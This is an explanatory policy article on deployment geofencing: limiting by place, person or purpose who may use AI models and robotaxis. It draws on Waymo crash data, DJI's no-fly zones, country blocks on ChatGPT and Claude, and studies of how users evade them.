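# Geofencing AI deployment: limiting where, by whom and for what a model may be used

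## What it means to restrict where an AI system operates

People can use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in most countries. Someone who tries to sign up from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea gets an "unsupported country" error, because those countries are not on the list of permitted countries in OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* OpenAI may also block or suspend existing accounts used from an unlisted country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, and it blocks customers whose payment method comes from one.

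This is a simple case of *deployment geofencing*, which means letting an AI system operate only inside a stated boundary of place, person or purpose. The word comes from location software, where a geofence is a virtual line around a real place. A haulage firm, for example, draws one on a map and gets an alert when a lorry crosses it. For AI, the boundary can also be a group of vetted users or a list of permitted tasks.

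The hope in each case is to keep a capable system in use while limiting the harm it does to others. Economists call this kind of harm a *negative externality*. In the case of AI, it is a cost that falls on people who are neither the user nor the provider of the system. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, the fraudster gains, the provider earns a subscription fee, and the recipients bear the loss.

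The use of an AI system can harm third parties inside or outside the boundary where that use takes place. *Local harm* falls inside the boundary, as when a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian in the district where it operates. *Spillover harm* falls outside it, as when a fraudster in a permitted country uses a model to empty a bank account in another country.

### Hosted models and open weights

Whether a provider can enforce a boundary depends on how it releases the model. A *hosted model* runs on the provider's own servers. Users type into a website or an app, or connect their own software through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), and they receive answers but not the model. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download and run its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out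 seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Its examples of hosted models include Claude 4, from the American company Anthropic, and its examples of open-weight models include Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

According to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, after release the host of a model can still monitor usage, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing.

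Open release is also irreversible. A company can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but cannot take them back, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Websites that host the files can delete them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Deletion does little against determined people who have kept a copy or know where to find one. Some open-weight models come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but the developer cannot see who breaks it.

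### Use of the tool without the file

*Structured access* means letting people use a model without giving them the model itself. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a model is both a file, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the file gives people both, while structured access gives them only the use of the tool, much as a keycard lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

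Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why it is hard to publish a model and hold back only the dangerous part. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it, so withholding the code did not separate good uses from bad ones. Shevlane considers this a general problem with dual-use technology, which serves both harmful and beneficial ends, because a user who knows enough to do the beneficial things usually knows enough to do the harmful ones.

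Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what, when and where. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the use controls. One way to build such a version is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires many outputs but no access to the weights, so a host may limit how many questions each customer can ask. Deployment geofencing is a use control, but it also depends on modification and reproduction controls.

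Shevlane regarded hosting as the natural way to enforce such restrictions, and thought control over software on the user's own machine "an uphill struggle". A developer can still issue licence keys that expire, or train a model to perform well only when it receives a secret key. Self-driving cars have to carry their software on board because they cannot count on an internet connection, but the maker can embed the software in hardware that the user cannot easily reach.

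### Place, person and purpose

A *place restriction* limits where people can use a system. The most familiar form is a country block. For instance, users can access Claude only if they are physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. A self-driving taxi that carries passengers only within one part of a city also has a place restriction.

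A *person restriction* depends on who the user is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot programme that gives people who defend computer systems fuller use of the company's models for security work, on the basis of identity and trust. The provider looks at the person because the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", may come from someone who is about to repair the software or someone who is about to attack it. Vetted-user programmes like this one rely on a *know-your-customer check*, a banking term for verifying a customer's identity, and sometimes ownership or profession, before granting access.

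A restriction may set several levels of access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for favouring defenders in cybersecurity, outlines three. Makers of major operating systems and security products would get the full model with minimal safeguards, other trusted organisations would get partial access, and everyone else would get a baseline version with safeguards against dangerous cyber uses.

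A *purpose restriction* limits what people may use a system for. When OpenAI first opened its GPT-3 models to outside developers, it did not want them to build open-ended chatbots, but its documentation indicated that a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. In Shevlane's example of how to build one, the application places a few sample questions and answers before the user's text, including one in which the chatbot declines to name a presidential candidate because it only does mathematics. The model may then follow the same pattern. Providers also use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses.

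In practice, these kinds of restriction are combined. Shevlane mentions a Google face-recognition service that worked only on a set of celebrities (purpose) and was open only to certain customers (person). Anthropic had long excluded users in China and some other countries, but Chinese firms kept reaching Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the exclusion to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is now excluded because of its ownership, even though its location is allowed. The policy in force since 12 November 2026 restricts access by both residence and ownership, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported. Similarly, US export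 law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's country.

### Measures that are easy to confuse with it

A total ban stops everyone from using a system, so it prevents the benefits as well as the harms. Deployment geofencing is for people who think those benefits are too great to give up.

Safety training differs from geofencing because it is meant to withhold a capability from every user in every country. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with stealing passwords, so that nobody gets that help. A geofence allows a capability for some users or uses. A mathematics-only chatbot turns away a question about politics, for example, but the same underlying model may answer it in another application. The distinction is less clear for classifiers, since a provider can run them on everyone's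 requests. A fair test for a geofence is whether the provider allows any user or use that it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI combines the two approaches in its cyber programme, applying refusals and automated monitoring by default and giving wider permissions to those it trusts.

Staged release restricts when a model is available. In 2019 OpenAI released smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model first, believing they would be less useful for things like fake news. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, not only at the dangerous things, and because nothing prevented people from modifying it. Other staged releases go to successively larger groups. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get a model immediately and the public gets the weights later. Access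 is restricted by person during the window, but this is still a staged release because the plan is to give everyone access eventually.

Data-residency rules are easily confused with geofencing because both involve location. Data residency concerns where a provider stores a customer's data, and inference residency concerns where the model processes the customer's requests. Anthropic (*Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*) and OpenAI (*Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*) offer both, mainly to customers who have regulations or internal policies to satisfy. Neither setting limits who may use the model or for what. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use, puts regional processing and OpenAI's list of allowed countries under the single heading of "jurisdiction-bounded inference", but a rule about where the server is doesn't restrict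 where the user is, or vice versa.

Controls on chips affect who can build or run a powerful model of their own, whereas a deployment boundary affects who can use a model that somebody else runs. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it treated the two as separate policies and also called for strong export controls. Some proposals would build rules into the hardware that could restrict deployment as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would block a training run above a set size, and might also refuse to run certain large models without particular safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody can deploy it without a key, and a third party has to approve the release. Such hardware could restrict the use of models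 held outside their developer's own servers.

### The containment argument

Roughly, the case for deployment geofencing is that it lets a system operate where it does good and keeps it away from where it would do harm. A restriction can achieve this only if five conditions hold.

1. The harm stays inside the boundary. Whatever damage permitted users do to others is local harm, and people outside are safe from it.
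2. The provider can check the boundary. It can tell reliably enough where a user is, who the user is, or what the answer is for, depending on the kind of restriction.
3. Excluded users stay out. They do not get access anyway, through resellers or borrowed credentials for example. Getting access anyway is *evasion*.
4. Nobody outside copies or replaces the capability. Excluded people do not steal the weights or distil the model, and they do not do the same thing with another model or tool, which is *substitution*. The broader term is *leakage*: harm or capability turns up outside the boundary even where the access rules hold, through copies, substitutes or activity that has moved elsewhere.
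5. Legitimate use survives. The restriction does not stop too much of the use it was supposed to preserve. Legitimate use that it does stop, by mistake or as a side effect, is *overblocking*.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. The first fails alone if only residents of one country can use a model, the checks are perfect and no copies exist anywhere, but a resident uses it to defraud pensioners abroad. The second fails alone if a provider cannot tell permitted users from excluded ones, but the excluded ones happen to obey the rules. The third fails alone if a provider verifies every customer correctly, but one of them then shares the password with a colleague.

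The fourth premise can fail without any change to the restricted model, for example if a rival publishes the weights of one that is about as good. It can also fail for some people and not for others. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability, and a well-funded criminal group may have several such routes when a small company's security team has none. A capability with no substitute this year may also have one next year.

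If any of the first four premises fails, harm can escape the restriction or arise outside it without the restricted model. If only the fifth fails, the harm stays contained, but the people who were supposed to benefit also lose the system, so the restriction has little advantage over a ban.

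## Which harms a boundary can contain

The containment argument assumes that harm stays inside the boundary. Whether it does depends mostly on how the harm reaches its victim. A self-driving taxi has to be on the same street as the pedestrian it hits, so if a city keeps such taxis out, none of them will hit anyone there, whatever the next city allows. Malicious code, by contrast, can do its damage from another continent.

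### Harm that crosses the boundary

A cyberattack travels over the same networks as ordinary internet traffic. Someone in one country can use a model to find a flaw in hospital software and then exploit it at a hospital in another country, whose government has no control over which models the attacker can use. Disinformation spreads in much the same way, since someone can write misleading posts anywhere and publish them on a platform that the targeted voters read.

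A pathogen would begin as a local harm. If someone used a model's advice to make one, the first infections would probably occur near the place of release, and travellers would then carry it across borders. Greenhouse gas emissions are global from the start. Carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply a data centre mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a country that refuses to host data centres gets the same warming as one that welcomes them. (The noise and the local air pollution do stay near the site.)

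A country that restricts a model only within its own territory remains exposed to harms caused from abroad. Suppose a government forbids anyone on its soil to use a hacking-capable model, and everyone obeys. The ban stops the attacks that residents would have launched with the model, but not attacks from abroad. If residents account for 5% of the damage that such attacks do to the country, the ban averts at most 5% of it. The country's own security teams also lose the model, so the country may end up worse off. A ban on robotaxis works better because any robotaxi that could hit the country's pedestrians would have to be on its roads.

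The provider of a hosted model can refuse users in any country, and the government of the provider's home country can require it to. Other governments have to hope that one of them acts. The home government may not act when most of the victims live abroad, because its country would give up the use of the system and get little of the safety in return.

The premise applies slightly differently to restrictions on who may use a model and for what purpose, because a group of vetted users has no territory. Nearly everyone a vetted security tester could harm is outside the group. These restrictions work only if the permitted users, or the permitted tasks, do little harm to anyone.

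### How much harm a restriction averts

A short calculation makes it easier to compare restrictions. Start with all the harm that a system would be expected to do to third parties if anyone could use it anywhere, for anything. Three numbers then determine how much of that harm a restriction averts:

- *f* is the share of the expected harm that comes from the uses that the restriction excludes.
- *e* is the share of that excluded harm that happens anyway because users evade the restriction.
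- *r* is the share of the rest that happens anyway because the excluded users do the same thing with an equally harmful substitute.

Evasion reduces the blocked share from *f* to *f*(1 − *e*), and substitution then brings back a fraction *r* of what remains. This gives:

share of harm averted = *f*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

Here are two illustrative cases. The inputs are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of any real system.

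| | Vehicle fleet | Hacking-capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm from excluded uses (*f*) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Harm-weighted evasion (*e*) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Substitution (*r*) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Harm averted** | **48%** | **about 20%** |
| Harm from permitted uses | 40% | 30% |
| Harm from evasion | 0% | 21% |
| Harm from substitutes | 12% | about 29% |

The restriction on the hacking model covers more of the harm than the restriction on the vehicles, but it prevents less than half as much. Passengers can't make a car leave its permitted area, and only a fifth of the harm returns through other vehicles. Some excluded users still gain access to the hacking model, and many of the rest find another tool.

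Because the terms multiply, a restriction that does well on two of them can still fail because of the third. Perfect identity checks would raise the share of harm averted by the hacking-model restriction from 20% to 28%. Removing every substitute, with evasion unchanged, would raise it to 49%. A provider can tighten its own checks but has little control over substitutes, which may include rival models.

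The evasion term has to count harm, not people, because the most dangerous users try hardest to get in. Suppose a restriction is meant to exclude 100 people. Ninety-five are curious or careless and would each do one unit of harm, while the other five are professional criminals who would each do 20. If four of the criminals and one of the others get in, only 5% of the people have evaded the restriction, but they account for 81 of the 195 units of harm, or about 42%. The restriction on the hacking model would avert about 27% of the harm if *e* were 0.05, but about 16% if it were 0.42. A provider that blocks 95% of unwanted sign-ups may therefore stop much less than 95% of the harm.

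Substitution also has to be weighted by harm because, as Commey notes, well-funded criminals may have other routes. The formula counts the harm that excluded users would do but not the harm they would prevent, for instance by finding flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

### Robotaxis and the operational design domain

Robotaxis are about the best case for geofencing. The harm they can cause is mostly local, the operator knows where each car is, and nobody has much to gain by taking one outside its permitted area.

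Engineers call a self-driving vehicle's boundary its *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry based on a standard from the engineering body SAE International, these conditions can include geography, surroundings, time of day and the type of road or traffic. A domain therefore combines a place restriction with other conditions. For example, a car might be allowed to drive on city streets but not motorways, or in rain but not snow.

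SAE also grades driving automation by level. Robotaxis are at Level 4, which means the car does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So every robotaxi in service has a boundary of some kind.

The operator's own vehicle enforces the boundary. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then get into a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road. A robotaxi usually has no driver to take over. The passenger chooses a destination but doesn't steer, and can't talk the car into leaving the area the way a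 user might try to talk a chatbot out of a rule.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may deploy such cars. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires a manufacturer to identify the domain in its application and to certify that it has designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, issues permits for passenger services. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists the domain of each company with a driverless deployment permit.

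A company must qualify in stages to operate autonomous vehicles in its domain. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages, which are testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe.

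Changing the domain later requires an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, at least another 25,000 test miles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns that manufacturers may need to allow for this delay when planning operational or technical changes.

Domains can still grow quickly. Until 21 November 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the city of Los Angeles. That day the California DMV extended its permission to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo had not announced when it would start using the new areas, so for a time it was allowed to operate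 in a much larger area than it served.

Officials can also shrink the area at short notice. Under the 2026 rules, local emergency officials may declare a temporary no-entry zone, for example around a fire, and the operator must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Rules like these are practical because one operator can send instructions to the whole fleet.

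These limits do not prevent harm inside the boundary. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise ended its driverless operations that October, and the CPUC lists its deployment permit as suspended. More recently, federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In such cases, the authority that allowed the cars to operate is accountable to the people they hurt and can order the cars off the road. Victims of harm that spills over the boundary may have no such authority to turn to.

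### Crash rates inside the permitted area

Researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities, but robotaxi companies have had to report incidents that few human drivers would mention to the police, such as scraping the underside of the car when entering a car park. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this difference by reading the incident reports.

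After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, the researchers had 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of them.

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so it is the only one whose crash rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that chance variation in the data leaves plausible) of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

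Waymo's overall crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human rate (interval 87% to 99%).

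Waymo's own tally covers the most miles, with 271.3 million driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and three serious ones where they would have had about 58. If the human rates are taken as exact, a standard calculation for small counts gives intervals of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones.

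Insurance claims, which come from separate records, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These are liability claims, which people make for damage someone else caused them, so they come closer than crash counts to measuring an externality.

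There is less evidence on people outside the car. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93, and nine that injured a cyclist, where they would have had 65. Teoh and colleagues had data on only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. Their interval for cyclists runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 3.7 times as many, so it doesn't show whether the cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do.

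The injury figures are also harder to interpret because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt, however well the cars drove. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's tally.

The estimated reduction in crashes depends a good deal on which human drivers are used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco. Both still find a large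 reduction in injury crashes there, about 76% in the IIHS data and 90% in Waymo's.

### What happens outside the permitted area

All of these figures come from places where the cars already had permission to drive, so they cannot show how the cars would do elsewhere. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways, where human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes. The cities in Waymo's own tally also get no appreciable snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to the places Waymo enters next.

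Companies also choose where to start, and they may choose easier conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. This doesn't prove Waymo had an easier task, because nobody has published how many miles each group drove on such roads, and dense city centres are hard in other ways. The study also could not match the human mileage exactly to Waymo's operating domain.

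Evidence on deaths is also limited, even inside the domain. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS study covered, but at the human rate there would have been only about one. Waymo considers its mileage still too low to test whether its rate of fatal crashes differs from that of human drivers.

This matters for the formula because *f* depends on the harm the cars would do in places they are kept out of, where there is little or no driverless record. The 25,000 miles that California requires before a company may enlarge its domain are too few to provide that evidence. At the human rate of about four crashes per million miles, they would produce an average of a tenth of a crash, so a car could be several times as dangerous as a human driver and still complete them without a crash. The regulator has to rely on the rest of the safety case, which may include simulation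 and records of hard braking and system failures.

The crash record also suggests that substitutes can be more harmful than what a restriction blocks. The worked case assumed that they were equally harmful and would bring back a fifth of the blocked harm. Someone who can't get a robotaxi may well take a human-driven car, and in the IIHS study human drivers crashed about three times as often as Waymo did. If every excluded robotaxi trip became a human-driven trip of the same length, and the robotaxi were as safe outside its domain as inside, the restriction would cause more crashes than it prevented. In the formula, *r* would be about 3, making the share of harm averted negative.

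The second "if" is doubtful. A car that has never driven in snow might do far worse in it than a human driver, in which case keeping it out would prevent crashes. The geofence makes sense as a precaution while the company gathers evidence, but less so once there is good evidence that the car is safer than the traffic it would replace. More robotaxis could also increase total traffic, which, as Teoh and colleagues note, could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public.

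### DJI's no-fly zones

A boundary also needs someone to keep it in force. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of civilian drones, introduced a geofence around airports in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone used GPS to compare its position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot if the drone was in or near a zone, and the drone would not fly into one. DJI later extended the system, and by 2015 it was working with the data company Airmap to add temporary restrictions, such as those over sports stadiums during events.

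On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing these zones in the United States. A software update turned the Restricted Zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" and replaced DJI's map with Federal Aviation Administration data, according to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025). Pilots now get an alert and decide whether to fly on. The change covers airports, power plants, emergency zones and the White House. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reported that DJI would also end the blocks in EU countries.

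Some people suspected that the decision was retaliatory. AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reported that DJI denied this and said it was following a longstanding plan. It was still illegal to fly into the restricted airspace without permission, but the drone no longer prevented it.

The update mattered most for careless pilots, because the old system had stopped them before they did anything wrong, while a warning stops only those who heed it. Drones under 250 grams are a particular concern because their pilots can switch off Remote ID, the signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) connected this to a collision the week before the update, when a DJI drone of that size damaged the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The blocks were still in place then, so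 their removal did not cause the collision, which if anything is evidence that the old geofence had gaps too.

Waymo could not make a similar change in California on its own. Its permission to operate depends on certifying that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a company that breaks the rules. Waymo also runs its own fleet, whereas DJI sells its drones to the public and had kept its no-fly blocks voluntarily. The provider of a hosted AI model runs its own system, as Waymo does, and can enforce a country block on every request, but like DJI it can drop the block whenever it likes unless a law requires it.

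## Blocking a model by country

To block a country, the provider of a hosted model has to determine which country each request comes from. It must infer this from several signals, any of which can be wrong.

### How a provider locates a user

The provider checks the network address first, because every request carries one. It looks the address up in a database that matches ranges of addresses to countries, and refuses the request if the country isn't on its list of allowed countries. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, so the provider can repeat it with every message.

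The provider may also ask for a phone number when someone opens an account. It checks the number's country code and texts a verification code, which the user enters to prove they can receive messages on that number. Early users of ChatGPT needed both a network address and a phone number from a permitted country, as Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy note in *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024).

A paying customer's card number is a further clue, since its first digits identify the bank that issued it and usually that bank's country. An app or browser can also request the device's location, which the device works out from satellite signals or nearby Wi-Fi networks.

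| Signal | What it shows | Whom it may wrongly admit | Whom it may wrongly refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection joins the public internet | Someone whose traffic passes through a server in a permitted country | An office worker whose employer routes traffic through an unlisted country |
| Phone number | That the user could receive a message on a number from that country | Someone with a borrowed or bought number | An immigrant who kept a number from home |
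| Payment card | Where the bank is | Someone who pays through another person | A student abroad who still uses a card from home |
| Device location | Where the device reports that it is | Someone whose device reports a false position | Someone who declines to share a position |

Device location comes closest to showing where the user is, but it is of little use when the customer is a business. API requests usually come from the company's server, and the people using its app may be anywhere.

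The most common problem with network addresses is the virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the provider receives the server's address instead of the user's. Companies use VPNs for security and many people use them for privacy, so a provider that refuses all VPN traffic also blocks permitted users. *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Claude users, including some in Russia, complained that Anthropic was closing accounts over VPN use. The company had not announced a change of policy.

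Websites often respond differently to VPN traffic. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared VPN and local connections to 1,157 websites in five countries, and found that 713 sites behaved differently over the VPN in at least one country. It did not investigate why, so the figure doesn't show how many sites had detected the VPN.

A provider can require several signals to agree, as online gambling companies often do. This makes accidental access from a blocked country less likely, but it also wrongly refuses more permitted users. If each of three checks wrongly refuses 2% of permitted users, and the errors are unrelated, a provider that requires all three will refuse about 6% of them. The extra checks are less effective against someone who buys access from a reseller, because the reseller can supply the address, the phone number and the payment.

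Some providers also ask for an identity document, but a passport proves citizenship, not location. In October 2026, Claude users said Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). A ban based on the passport alone would exclude a Russian citizen living in Berlin, whom the location rule allows because Germany is a supported country.

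EconoTimes reported that an identity check can follow access from an unsupported region, so some of these users may instead have connected from Russia beforehand. It also found that some users with Chinese passports lost their accounts after verification, while others continued to use Claude.

### Blocks by providers and blocks by governments

A user can also lose access because their own government blocks the service. A provider refuses requests when they reach its servers, whereas a government can order internet companies on its territory not to carry the traffic, or forbid local firms to offer the service.

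OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the government's firewall also keeps people there from reaching it. Any figure for ChatGPT use in China therefore reflects both blocks, and researchers can't tell how much OpenAI's block alone reduces use.

A government usually blocks a model to protect or control people in its own territory. A provider may do so to obey the law, keep its technology from a rival country or prevent harm to people elsewhere. The containment argument is about preventing harm elsewhere, so it depends mainly on the provider's block.

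In Italy the two were combined. In 2023 the country's data protection authority demanded that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT, and OpenAI did the blocking.

### ChatGPT in scientific preprints

OpenAI does not publish figures for use in countries it blocks, so Bao and colleagues estimated them from the way scientists write. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers collected abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. They counted a preprint as coming from a restricted country only if all its authors worked in one.

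Scientists had used ChatGPT on an estimated 12.6% of preprints by August 2023. The estimate was 22.29% for China, compared with 11.07% for countries with legal access.

The paper's summary says use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries. This seems to mean percentage points, because 22% is about twice 11% and the detailed results are in points. After adjustment for field and month, use was 7.9 points higher in restricted countries among preprints in biology and medicine (95% interval 6.5 to 9.3). In the paper's other collection, which is mostly computer science, physics and mathematics, the difference was only 2.2 points (0.6 to 3.8).

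Classifier error can't explain the large gap between China and the permitted countries. In tests on biology and medicine abstracts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of those written by humans and missed 4% of those polished by ChatGPT. In the other collection, it wrongly flagged about 4% and missed 7%. It probably misses more in practice, because the polished abstracts in the tests were made with the same set of ChatGPT prompts as those in the training data. But to create the gap, it would have to miss far more in permitted countries than in China.

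Error matters more for the first two months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers analyzed this period separately because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot, so they could be nearly certain which model people had used. They found no significant difference in use between restricted and permitted countries, and took this as a sign that the block had not reduced it.

However, there was very little use to compare. In biology and medicine, the model's baseline estimate for the period was 2.6%, but the classifier had flagged 2.0% of preprints from permitted countries before ChatGPT existed. In the other collection, use appeared to be 2.1 percentage points lower in restricted countries, but the classifier's false-positive rate was already 1.7 points lower there. The early result is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

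China produced over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries in the sample, and Russia and Iran produced nearly all the rest. Use in the other restricted countries was also higher than in permitted ones, though lower than in China.

A better test would follow one country before and after it gained access. Ukraine gained access in February 2023, Saudi Arabia in August, and Egypt and Vietnam in November, but these countries posted too few preprints to affect the results.

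Demand is the hardest factor to rule out. A Chinese biologist who has to publish in English gets more from a tool that polishes English than an American biologist does. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* reports that other researchers analysed over a million papers and preprints and found more signs of AI use in countries with fewer English speakers.

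Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries. This makes language a less likely explanation, but Chinese scientists may differ from South Korean ones in other ways, such as how strongly their employers reward publication.

Nobody knows how much researchers in China would have used ChatGPT without the block. If the block halved use, about 45% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT without it, four times the rate in permitted countries, which seems unlikely. But the data would also fit a smaller reduction, such as from 30% to 22%. The study is strong evidence that many researchers in China used ChatGPT despite the block, but much weaker evidence for its conclusion that the block was ineffective.

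The researchers also caution that scientists may be more able or more motivated than other workers to get round restrictions. Other evidence supports this. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) found that as chatbots spread, Google searches for physics topics fell in most of the countries it covered but held steady or rose in Iran, where access to ChatGPT is limited. Iranian students may have kept using Google because the block kept them away from chatbots, but the study doesn't establish this, and Iran differs from the other countries in many ways.

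*Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), an interview study of Chinese university students, shows how access to ChatGPT can depend on personal circumstances. Two students, one in philosophy and one in medicine, had never used it because they had no VPN or overseas account. Another had used her boyfriend's account until they broke up. All the students had used Chinese chatbots such as Kimi and Doubao, so the block did not leave them without AI.

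### Italy's four-week ban

Italy's ban has a clear start and end, which makes its effects easier to measure than those of the block on China. Italy's data protection authority imposed the ban on 31 March 2023, citing privacy concerns. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after responding to those concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They followed over 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days, which cancels out anything that affected all three.

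In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release new software. Over the following three working days, the researchers found no significant difference. They suggested that programmers lost time looking for ways round the ban and then found them.

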